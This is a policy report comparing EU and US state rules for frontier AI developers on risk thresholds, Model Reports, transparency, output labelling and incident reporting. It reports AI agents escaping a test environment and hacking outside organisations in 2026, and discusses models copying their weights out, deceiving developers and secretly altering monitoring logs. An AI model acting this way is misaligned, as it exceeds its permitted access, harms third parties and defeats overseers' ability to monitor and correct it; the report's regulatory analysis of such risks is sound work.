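Suppose a company has signed the Code, earned $2 billion last year and is training a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It has adopted METR's eight-hour tier for cyber offence. As a safety margin, it treats the tier as reached once a model can solve half the challenges that take an expert six hours. Its previous model could solve two-hour challenges.

At a trigger point during training, the new model scores four hours on a quick automated test. That is below the limit but twice the earlier result, so the company tests it more thoroughly. With better tools and some additional training on hacking tasks, the model reaches seven hours, which places it in the tier only because of the safety margin.

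METR's template requires a company to protect model weights to "SL3" before it develops a model that reaches this tier. SL3 is a security level set by the research organisation RAND and meant to stop most malicious attackers. If the company's security falls short, it must hold off further training until it meets that level, though with a good forecast it would have known this months earlier.

The company must also find an outside evaluator for the cyber risk, since the new model clearly scores higher than the old one. A 20-day public call followed by 20 business days of testing would take about eight weeks. Meanwhile, the company prepares the safeguards for release. The template calls for identity checks on customers who want the advanced hacking abilities, and the company might also block dangerous requests from everyone else. Its own team and the outside evaluators try to break these safeguards.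 If they succeed, the company repairs the safeguards and assesses the model again.

Once a developer judges the remaining risk acceptable, it explains why in its Model Report to the AI Office and can release the model. The Code doesn't require it to wait for the Office's approval. If the safeguards keep failing, the developer must withhold the model or limit access until the risk is acceptable.

Under SB 53, the outcome depends on what the company wrote in its framework. If it published the same framework in California, it must carry out the same security measures and identity checks there or risk a fine. It must also summarise its assessment and the extent of any outside testing in its transparency report. If its engineers already use the model, the risks of that use belong in its next summary to the state.

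Suppose a competitor outside the EU market has written a separate framework for California. It sets its threshold at 40-hour challenges, tests the model only with its own staff and promises no identity checks. The seven-hour result falls below that threshold, so the competitor can release the model immediately, as long as it follows its framework and reports its assessment accurately.

### Should developers set their own limits?

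Supporters of this approach argue that testing methods change too quickly for legislation. METR's eight-hour threshold dates from 2025, and if a legislature had put it in a statute, changing it would have required another bill. The Code avoids this by requiring "state of the art" methods, which it defines as going beyond accepted best practice, so the standard rises as methods improve. A company could also train its model to pass a fixed official test without making the model safer.

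The second argument is that developers see a model first, know how they trained it and employ many of the people who can test it. SB 53's findings say that lawmakers can protect consumers while using "industry expertise". A California Legislature analysis described the bill as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency to keep developers safe and accountable.

The main objection is that a company can write a weak framework and fully comply with it, as the competitor with the 40-hour threshold illustrates. The state laws may even encourage vagueness, because a company could later break any precise promise it makes. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that recent reviews had found almost no developers with defined limits for acceptable risk, and that commercial interests could easily interfere with caution.

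CSET argues that because the Code makes developers define their risk tiers in advance, they can't simply raise their tolerance when a profitable model turns out to be dangerous. This does constrain developers, but only to a limited extent, because signatories can revise their frameworks if they record what changed and why. California gives developers 30 days to publish a material change, and SB 53 doesn't expressly require them to wait for publication before relying on it.

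Publication may also act as a check, because journalists, customers and researchers can criticise a weak framework. This works only if outsiders can tell a weak framework from a strong one, and companies may redact trade secrets and security details. The state laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and New York's regulator can add reporting requirements.

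In the EU, a company must also justify its limits to the AI Office. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, doubts that this is enough. She argues that the Office has little power over the definitions it must enforce, and that developers don't have to disclose choices such as when to stop testing as separate decisions. This somewhat overstates the problem for signatories of the Code, who must keep track of their key decisions and justify their choice of methods if the Office asks. The public has no right to ask for this, and Martino Lena proposes a public classification of these choices that would make them visible but leave the decisions to companies.

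The objection is therefore stronger against the state laws than against the Code. A state can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework or leaving out a required topic, but has little basis for penalising one whose limits are too lax. The AI Office can reject a poor justification, if it has the staff and confidence to do so.

Both arguments for self-set limits also support a developer's choice of methods better than its choice of acceptable risk. Knowing how to test a model for hacking ability doesn't qualify a company to decide how much danger other people should bear. A government could set the acceptable level of risk and leave the testing to developers. But a legal limit of, say, one chance in a million per year would be almost impossible to enforce as long as a company can express its risk estimate as "moderate".

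## What must a developer document, disclose and label?

Developers document their models for the public, regulators and companies that build products on those models. The EU requires far more detail than the US states but lets developers keep most of it confidential, while the states make developers publish most of what they require. Labels on AI output help anyone who comes across a picture or recording find out whether AI made it.

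### Model cards and transparency reports

In California, a developer can meet the duty to publish a transparency report by putting the required information in a model card or system card, according to the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. New York has the same rule, according to Gluck. The Illinois bill also contained it in May 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026). Neither the EU nor any of the three states requires anything called a model card.

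Every frontier developer must disclose its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow its safety framework.

The transparency report is due by the day of release. Giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it doesn't count as a release, and a model used only by the developer's own staff needs no report. A substantially modified version of an existing model needs a new report, but a large developer explains in its own framework how it decides whether a change is substantial. A company that updates its model every few weeks therefore has some say over how often it reports.

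In SB 53's findings, California's legislators called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the law standardises only the topics that reports must cover. One company could summarise its hacking tests in a table of scores and another in a single sentence, and both might comply. Illinois also requires large developers to provide the risk summaries in a machine-readable format, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. That will make the summaries easier to collect, but they will be hard to compare unless developers also agree on what to measure.

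The start date for the Illinois transparency reports is less clear. Wilson Sonsini says most of the act's provisions take effect in January 2027, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) mentions only the disclosure statement and the whistleblower rules for that date. The Illinois General Assembly's May version of the bill set a 2028 date for the framework and the audit but not for the transparency report, which supports a 2027 start for the reports. Large developers may therefore have to report summaries of assessments for a year under a framework that Illinois doesn't yet require, though most will already have one because of California.

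The state laws also require large developers to publish the framework itself, apart from any redactions. Signatories of the EU Code publish only summaries of their framework and Model Reports, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They don't have to publish a summary of a Model Report if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. A company that operates in both California and the EU will probably publish the fuller Californian version for everyone.

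### Training data

The EU's public summary of training content follows a Commission template. In it, the developer lists the main sources, including the web domains that supplied the most material, and describes the measures it took to respect copyright holders' objections and remove illegal content.

California's AB 2013 covers many more companies. According to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, the developer of any generative AI system or service released since 1 January 2022 and available to Californians must post documentation about its training data. Developers had to post the first documentation by 1 January 2026, and must post again before each later release or substantial modification. The duty doesn't depend on training compute, so it applies to small image generators as well as frontier models. Developers must disclose, among other things, the sources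 or owners of their datasets, whether the data include copyrighted or personal material, and whether they used synthetic data.

Neither document contains the training data itself. A novelist might learn that a developer trained on a particular collection of books, but she would still have to find out whether her novel was in it.

### The Model Report

The most detailed document in any of these regimes is the Model Report, which signatories of the EU Code give to the AI Office for each model with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of that part of the Code, describes what the report contains.

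The company first describes the model's architecture, training, abilities and tendencies, and how people use it, including any use in developing or supervising other models. It explains which principles the model should follow, which take priority when they conflict, and which topics the model should refuse. It also supplies the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything.

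Next, the company must justify in detail why it considers the risks acceptable, including the safety margins it used. It must also identify the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The company in the earlier hacking example might write that its justification depends on identity checks for customers, and would fail if a new tool let the model solve much longer challenges. A company must also describe how it decided to go ahead and whether outside evaluators influenced that decision.

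The company must support its argument with all the test results relevant to understanding the systemic risks. It must explain how it ran and scored each test, how hard it tried to bring out the model's abilities, and how the scores compare with human scores where that comparison makes sense. It must also compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk from the model at full capability, and describe its safeguards, their limitations and its security measures.

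For each relevant evaluation, the company includes at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. These help readers interpret the score, which can be misleading on its own. A model may fail a hacking task because it lacks the skill, because it refused to try, or because the test software crashed, and someone who reads the transcript can usually tell which. Random selection stops the company from choosing flattering examples.

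Five random samples are too few to reliably catch rare behavior. If a model behaves suspiciously in one run out of twenty, five samples have only about a 23% chance of including such a run, and the AI Office would need 59 for a 95% chance. The Office can ask for more samples, and even if it doesn't, the company must add any transcripts that materially affect the understanding of a risk. But the Office has to suspect a problem before it asks, or trust the company to disclose unfavorable transcripts.

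The company attaches any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow. It must also explain its choice of outside evaluator or, if none took part, show that one of the Code's exceptions applied.

In the Model Report, the company also describes in general terms how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, how later models may differ, and which new safeguards it intends to add. It must mention developments with wider consequences, such as a far more efficient architecture, a better way to train models across many sites, or signs that people can no longer easily follow a model's written reasoning. This information is useful to the AI Office because more efficient methods make its compute threshold less reliable.

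### Deadlines and updates

The AI Office must have access to the Model Report by the time the company releases the model. The company can delay the report by up to 15 business days if it immediately sends an interim version and the Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim version must contain the justification for release and the wider developments, but it need not include the test results or the evaluators' reports, so the Office may not see this evidence until about three weeks after release. California allows no such delay, so the public could read a summary of the test results before the AI Office receives the full results.

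A company must also update its Model Report if something forces it to repeat its full risk assessment after release, such as a finding that its tests were unreliable. If the company itself causes the change, for example by giving the model new tools, it must finish the update before releasing the new version. Otherwise, it must finish the update within a "reasonable amount of time".

For its most capable models on the market, a signatory must also send the Office an update at least every six months. It can skip this if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every risk. Each update includes a log of what changed and why, and is due within five business days of the company's final approval.

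| | Model Report (EU Code) | Transparency report (California) |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | AI Office | Anyone |
| Author | Signatories with systemic-risk models | All frontier developers; risk summaries from large ones only |
| Deadline | Release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim version | Release |
| The model | Architecture, training, behaviour, versions, system prompt | Release date, languages, output types, intended uses, restrictions |
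| Case for release | Detailed justification and what would undermine it | Not required |
| Tests | All relevant results and methods, with at least five random samples per evaluation | Summaries of assessments and results |
| Outside evaluators | Their available reports, and reasons for the choice or for having none | Extent of their involvement |
| Future plans | Next six months | Not required |
| Later versions | Updates after material changes, and at least every six months for the most capable models | New report for a substantially modified model |

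Smaller companies may give less detail in a Model Report. A signatory can also cover several models in one report if the risk assessment of one makes sense only with reference to the others.

### Other records for regulators

Most developers of general-purpose models don't write a Model Report, because their models don't carry systemic risk. They keep the technical documentation that Article 53 requires. The transparency chapter in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* commits signatories to keep this documentation current and give the AI Office the relevant parts on request. National authorities can obtain it through the Office when they strictly need it. An authority investigating a recruitment tool, for instance, might need to know about the model inside it, which another company built.

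Signatories with systemic-risk models keep an additional file for at least ten years after release. It describes in detail the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards, and, as far as the company knows, its integration into products.

California's regulator receives much less. The main regular document is a summary of risks from internal use, which large frontier developers send to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every quarter. SB 53 doesn't prescribe the summary's content or length. Only staff with a specific need to know may see it, and the state's public records law doesn't apply to it. From 2027 the Office will publish a yearly report with anonymised information about safety incidents, but SB 53 doesn't require the report to cover the internal-use summaries, so the public may never learn even how many the Office received.

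Gluck reports that New York's Department of Financial Services can share its internal-use summaries with other government bodies. California's law expressly allows the state to share incident reports and whistleblowers' reports, but doesn't mention sharing internal-use summaries.

New York also requires a large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement giving its business names and addresses, three points of contact, and its major owners. For a privately held company, the major owners are everyone who has held at least 5% of it or its parent in the past five years; for a publicly held company, the threshold is 50%. The developer must renew the statement every two years and whenever its ownership or other reported information changes materially. The department publishes a list of the companies that have filed, but leaves out their points of contact.

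### Information for companies that build on the model

The EU requires developers to give downstream providers enough information to understand a model's abilities and limits and meet their own legal duties. A firm building a customer-service chatbot on the model would need to know which tasks the model is meant for, what kinds and lengths of input it accepts, and how to connect it to other software. The firm has no right to see the Model Report, even if its product depends on a model with systemic risk.

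The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois have no equivalent duty. A firm there can read the transparency report and ask the developer for more, but a small customer may have little bargaining power. Developers that already prepare this information for European customers could easily give it to American ones.

### What developers may withhold

Under SB 53, a developer may remove material from its published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe the kind of material it removed and its reasons, as far as it can without giving away the secret, and keep the full version for five years. For example, it could leave out the exact prompts that defeated its safeguards, but would normally have to disclose that it had done so.

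SB 53 doesn't require the developer to send the unredacted documents to the state, which makes excessive redactions hard to challenge. Illinois partly addresses this from 2028, when, according to Wilson Sonsini, a yearly auditor will have access to the unredacted documents, subject to any security and confidentiality rules the developer imposes. The developer then publishes a redacted copy of the audit report and sends the same copy to the state.

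In the EU, by contrast, a company must give the AI Office its whole Model Report, unless national security laws require redactions. The Office must protect the information under Article 78 of the AI Act. The company can leave out of the public summary anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The Code doesn't require it to mark or explain these omissions, so readers may not realise that anything is missing.

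### False statements

SB 53 forbids all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also forbids large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban isn't limited to the documents the law requires, so it should also cover a blog post or an executive's remarks at a conference.

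A statement is exempt only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. For example, a company might announce that its model gives no useful help with designing a biological weapon. The exemption probably protects the company if it relied on careful tests that later proved inadequate, but an honest belief is unlikely to be enough if the company never ran any tests.

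New York and Illinois have similar bans. Wilson Sonsini notes that in the EU, a developer risks a fine if it gives the AI Office inaccurate information in response to a formal request. The Office can check a claim against detailed results, but California has only a short summary, so it will often depend on an employee to reveal that a statement was false.

### Labels on AI output in the EU

Article 50 of the AI Act applies to systems, so its duties fall on the company that offers a chatbot or image generator, whether or not that company trained the model. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate sound, images, video or text must mark the output in a way that software can detect.

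Deployers must disclose, in a way people can see or hear, deepfakes (realistic fakes of people, places or events) and AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The text rule doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. All these duties now apply, including to older systems, whose extra time for marking output ended on 2 December 2026.

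Providers mainly use two kinds of mark, metadata and watermarks. Metadata is information attached to a file, such as the name of the system and the date. A digital signature shows whether anyone has altered the metadata, but a screenshot or a careless upload can remove the metadata entirely. A watermark is a slight change to the pixels or sound that software can detect but people don't notice. It often survives copying, but it holds less information than metadata, and a determined person may still destroy it.

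*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* announced the European Commission's voluntary code on these duties, published on 10 June 2026. It is separate from the Code for general-purpose models. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) describes the code's two parts, one on marking by providers and the other on visible labels by deployers. Signatories use several layers of marking, including digitally signed metadata, because no single mark is reliable, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Companies that do not sign can use other methods, but should be able to explain how these satisfy Article 50.

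### Labels on AI output in California

California's legislature planned to start its labelling law, SB 942, in January 2026 but postponed it to 2 August. The law initially applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users and required providers to offer an optional visible label, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). On 30 September, SB 1000 removed the user threshold and the visible-label requirement, with immediate effect.

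California's current rules require anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in the state to put a hidden disclosure in the system's images, video and audio where technically feasible (Morrison Foerster, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements*, 2026). The disclosure must include a unique identifier and state the provider, the system and its version, the time and date, and whether the system created or altered the content. Minor edits such as cropping and resizing don't trigger the duty. Systems designed mainly as assistive technology are exempt until 2029.

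The provider must also offer a free verification tool, either its own or a third party's. A user uploads a file or enters a link, and the tool shows any disclosure it finds. But each provider only has to cover content from its own system, so a journalist with a suspicious video might have to try a dozen tools. Even if none of them found a disclosure, that wouldn't prove the video was real. Shared third-party tools could reduce the number of checks.

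If a provider knows that an identifiable licensee has disabled the disclosures, it has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee. A licensee that receives such a notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and must report back. If it doesn't, the provider reports the licensee to the Attorney General. Providers don't have to look for violations, which leaves a gap for open-weight models, since the developer usually doesn't know who has downloaded the model or what they have changed.

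From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must detect these disclosures and show them to users, and websites that host generative AI systems may not knowingly offer non-compliant ones. Requirements for makers of cameras and recorders begin in 2028.

| | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden marks | Images, video, audio and text | Images, video and audio |
| Visible labels | Deepfakes and some public-interest text | Not required of providers since SB 1000 |
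| Free checking tool | Not specified in Article 50 | Required |
| Main duties began | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026, revised 30 September |

In a statement included in *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*, from Senator Josh Becker's office, the academics who led the EU code's work on marking described the two sets of rules as aligned. That is fair for images, video and audio, where a provider can probably design one hidden mark for both places, but not for text. A company that offers a writing assistant must mark its output in the EU, but SB 942 doesn't require it to mark the same text in California. Plain text is also hard to mark, because it has no pixels to adjust and loses its metadata when someone copies and pastes it.

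## When must an incident be reported, and to whom?

Incident reports, unlike Model Reports and transparency reports, can't be planned around a model's release, so the rules have to specify in advance which events must be reported and what starts the reporting period. The EU's definition covers a wide range of harms. California, New York and Illinois share a much narrower definition, although it includes one kind of event that the EU's may not cover.

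### Serious incidents in the EU

Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of these harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

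The AI Omnibus left this definition unchanged, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, from September 2025, deals with high-risk systems but interprets the same definition. In the Commission's view, an incident causes a harm if the harm wouldn't have happened without it, even when a person's decision comes in between. One example is an AI tool that misreads a medical scan and leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. Serious harm to health includes any condition that puts someone in hospital, and a psychological illness that stops them functioning from day to day. Property damage generally counts only if it makes the property unusable for its purpose and exceeds 5% of the purchase price. The draft limits the fundamental-rights category to significant, large-scale interference,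 so that authorities don't receive many reports that need no action.

The Act's definition of a serious incident refers to AI systems, but developers of the most capable models have a separate reporting duty. The Code of Practice connects the two by covering harm that a model's involvement led to. It also adds a category not in the Act's list, the "serious cybersecurity breach", which includes the theft of a model's weights and a model copying itself out of secure storage. A signatory must therefore report a serious theft even if nobody has yet been harmed by it. A developer that hasn't signed the Code could argue that such a theft isn't a serious incident, unless the loss itself counts as serious harm to property.

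### Two EU reporting duties

The AI Act has separate reporting duties for models and systems, and they are easy to confuse because they use the same definition and similar deadlines.

| | Article 55 | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| Main recipient | AI Office | Market surveillance authority in the country where the incident happened |
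| Deadline in the Act | "Without undue delay" | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| Deadline in the Code | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | None, since the Code covers only models |

The deadlines in Article 73 are binding law, while the Code's deadlines apply only to its signatories. Developers who haven't signed it must work out for themselves what "without undue delay" means in Article 55. A developer whose general-purpose model doesn't carry systemic risk has no duty under Article 55.

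One event can trigger both duties. Suppose a recruitment tool built on a model with systemic risk rejects thousands of women because of their sex. The company that sells the tool would report to the national authority within 15 days, or within two if the problem is widespread enough across member states. If the model's behaviour led to the discrimination, the model's developer would also report to the AI Office.

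The company that sells the tool must also investigate. Before telling the authorities, it can't alter the system in a way that might affect a later inquiry into the causes, for example by overwriting log files.

The Article 55 duty already applies, but the Article 73 duty probably has little practical effect until the postponed duties on high-risk systems begin, which for many systems is December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

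### Critical safety incidents in the US states

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
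- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) and the Illinois act also contain this list. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, so on the natural reading it materialises only when harm on that scale occurs. The comparison below assumes a model that both sets of rules cover.

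| Event | EU Code | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy the model's weights, but nobody is hurt | Reportable | Not reportable |
| A chatbot's advice leads to a user's death | Reportable | Probably not reportable |
| Criminals direct the model in an attack that permanently destroys a hospital's patient records | Reportable | Probably not reportable |
| The model secretly alters the logs its developer uses to monitor it, and no harm follows | Probably not reportable | Reportable if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

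Whether the chatbot case must be reported depends on what "loss of control" means, which the state laws don't define. A model that gives dangerous advice has malfunctioned, but its developer can still change it or switch it off.

Deception is the only one of the four that doesn't require anyone to suffer harm. The model must deceive its developer, so misleading a customer isn't enough. Deception also doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. This exclusion stops companies from having to report every successful safety experiment, but it also means a company could learn something alarming from such an experiment and not have to report it. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no broad US duty to disclose dangerous behaviour publicly before it causes concrete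 harm.

Under the EU's Code, worrying behaviour that causes no harm can also go unreported, because a near miss alone doesn't require an incident report. The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Signatories include data on near misses when these seem connected to an actual serious incident.

The rules also differ on unreleased models. Signatories of the Code promise to report serious incidents throughout a model's life, which may be more than the AI Act requires, because the Act excludes research and development before release. The state laws have no such exclusion, and their reporting forms must include a question about whether an incident involved internal use of the model.

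### What starts the clock

For signatories of the Code, the time runs from the moment they become aware of their model's involvement in an incident. They needn't have proved that the model caused the harm, because a reasonable suspicion is enough. They then have:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
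- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations

The Code allows later reports only in "exceptional circumstances", which it doesn't define.

In California, a developer has 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it. A company that is still investigating could argue that it has discovered only a possible incident. New York leaves less room for this argument. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) requires a developer to report within 72 hours of either determining that an incident has occurred or learning enough to establish a reasonable belief that one has. The belief will usually come first, so a cautious company would count from then. Illinois also sets a 72-hour deadline but uses only the reasonable-belief test.

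All three states require faster reporting in emergencies. If a developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The laws don't clearly state that this warning replaces the ordinary report, so a developer should send both.

### Who receives the report, and what it contains

| | EU Code | California | New York | Illinois |
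|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | AI Office, and national authorities where applicable | Office of Emergency Services | An office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| First report | Seven items, including the harm, the chain of events and the response | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description, any link to internal use | Same as California | Same as California |
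| Later reports | At least every four weeks until resolved; final report within 60 days of resolution | Optional amendments | Optional amendments | Optional amendments |
| Public information | No incident report to publish | Yearly anonymised report from 2027 | Yearly anonymised report from 2028 | Yearly anonymised report by January 2029 |

A state report can be very short. The developer gives the date, explains why the event qualifies and adds "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The state laws don't require the developer to report the cause if it finds it later, but New York's regulator may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, including for information gathered after an incident, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026).

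The EU asks for more, in stages. A signatory's first report covers:

- the start and end dates
- the harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events
- the model involved
- the available evidence of the model's role
- the company's response
- anything the company recommends that the authorities do

The company notes anything it doesn't know yet. A root cause analysis, which describes the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed, can wait until a later report. So can related patterns from the company's monitoring, such as a series of near misses.

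An incident counts as resolved when the company has taken measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. Even an incident that caused a death can be resolved under this definition. Once an incident is resolved, the company has 60 days to submit its final report. It keeps its records for at least five years.

On 4 November 2025, the European Commission published a form for reporting serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The law firm act legal says in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that one would expect the form to have a clear field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

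A developer may not be the first to know about an incident, especially in a product that somebody else built. Signatories must therefore also check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must tell users and downstream companies about any direct channels for reporting incidents to the signatory or the authorities. The states also let the public report to the regulator. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a confidential portal that accepts reports from developers and the public. The state agencies must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

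The states could eventually accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of their own. California's reporting section, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, lets the Office of Emergency Services designate federal rules that are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that chooses to follow a designated federal rule violates California law if it breaks that rule. New York would still require developers to send it a copy of each federal report when they file it, and Illinois would accept only a federal rule that also requires independent audits.

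### A worked timeline

Suppose a developer learns at noon on Monday 1 March 2027 that thieves have stolen a model's weights and that the theft has led to a person's injury. The developer had no earlier sign of either. It trained the model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and has signed the Code, and all four sets of rules apply.

| Due | Report | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Noon, Tuesday 2 March | Warning to the police or another suitable authority | Only if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
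| Noon, Thursday 4 March | New York and Illinois | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that the incident has occurred |
| Saturday 6 March | First report to the AI Office | Five days from awareness, for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Tuesday 16 March | California | 15 days from discovery |

The event qualifies in all three states because the theft of the model's weights resulted in bodily injury. A broken wrist would be enough, since this part of the definition doesn't require the injury to be serious. The company must give the 24-hour warning by Tuesday if the thieves are still using the model to plan attacks on people. If they used it only once and police have recovered every copy, there may be no imminent danger, and so no need for the warning.

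In the EU, the company has five days to report the theft. It would normally have 15 days to report serious harm to the victim's health and ten to report a death, but neither extends the deadline for the breach. The Code counts these periods in days, although it uses business days for Model Reports, so a deadline that falls on a weekend may not move to Monday.

If the company had discovered the theft earlier, on Saturday 20 February, its EU report would have been due first, on 25 February, before it knew that anyone was hurt. The theft alone wouldn't have started the reporting period in any of the three states. If the company had then seen convincing evidence of the injury at noon on Friday 26 February, its New York and Illinois reports would have been due at noon on 1 March, even if it was still checking the evidence.

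The EU requires further reports after the first. If the company files on 6 March and hasn't resolved the incident, it must send an update by 3 April and another by 1 May. If it resolves the incident on 10 May, its final report is due by 9 July. By then, the three states may have received only a date and a few paragraphs.

### Speed against accuracy

New York's legislators argued with Governor Kathy Hochul over how quickly companies should report. She proposed California's 15-day deadline and a duty to report only incidents that had definitely occurred, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Legislative leaders won the 72-hour deadline and the reasonable-belief test in the final negotiations. Illinois then adopted the 72-hour deadline too, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as considerably shorter than California's.

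California's longer deadline is hard to justify on grounds of accuracy alone. A longer period does help a company find out what happened before it alarms a regulator. After a theft of weights, for example, it may take days of forensic work to connect a particular injury to the stolen copy. But the authorities may be able to prevent further harm in those days, and they can act on an uncertain report if the company makes the uncertainty clear. The state forms are short and developers can correct them later, so early reporting is not much of a burden. The narrow definition should also keep false alarms rare.

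The Code addresses the same problem by letting companies report basic facts first and causes later. Its deadlines are shortest for infrastructure failures and cyberattacks, presumably because these can spread while the company investigates. Companies have longer to report a death, where establishing the model's role may take more time and a faster report can't help the victim. But a faster report could protect other users if the model is still giving them the same advice, and the Code has no equivalent of the states' 24-hour warning for such a case.

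### Confidentiality and public learning

The public can't normally see an incident report. All three states exempt these reports from their public records laws, and EU law requires the AI Office to protect confidential information it receives. The agencies can share reports with other parts of government. California and Illinois must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security before doing so, while New York can choose whether to consider them.

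A useful incident report may explain exactly how someone defeated a safeguard, so publishing it before other developers have fixed the same weakness would help attackers. Confidentiality may also lead companies to write more candidly, since competitors and claimants' lawyers can't read the reports. But it can leave other developers unaware of a weakness they share, because none of these laws guarantees that the regulator will warn them.

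The states' yearly reports will only partly fill the gap. Johnson (2025), a reporter for CalMatters, points out that California's report will be anonymous, so the public won't learn which models were involved. So few companies train frontier models that if California received only one report in a year, even a brief description might identify the developer, and the state might then publish almost nothing. The reports will also be slow. The March 2027 theft would probably first appear in the California and New York reports of January 2028, and Illinois's first report is due a year later.

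### Reporting without admitting fault

Under the Code, signatories and the AI Office start from the principle that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". Without this principle, a company's lawyers might advise waiting until they were sure the model had caused the incident, which would defeat the purpose of a two-day or five-day deadline. act legal compares the principle to the EU's treatment of personal data breaches, where notifying the authorities doesn't automatically lead to a penalty, but says it is not yet clear whether the principle will hold in practice.

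Despite this principle, nothing in the Code's reporting rules stops the AI Office from acting if a root cause analysis shows that the company ignored a known weakness. The reporting sections of the three state laws contain no similar statement about fault. However, Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026) preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm, so a company that reports the stolen weights can still blame the thieves.

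## Did the reporting rules catch the incidents of 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. An agent is a model set up to carry out a task over many steps using software tools. California and the EU both had reporting rules in force by then. California officials said the attack fell below the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, though lawyers disagree about whether it had to.

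### What happened

During an internal test of its models' hacking abilities, OpenAI lost control of AI agents, which attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, as Boone reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The company says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days, that hundreds of agents took part, and that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of an escape in the weeks before.

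Other cases soon came out. At the end of July, Anthropic said its models had hacked into three organisations during testing, according to Fortune (2026). The same month, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported nineteen cases of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people across ten evaluation runs (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 2026).

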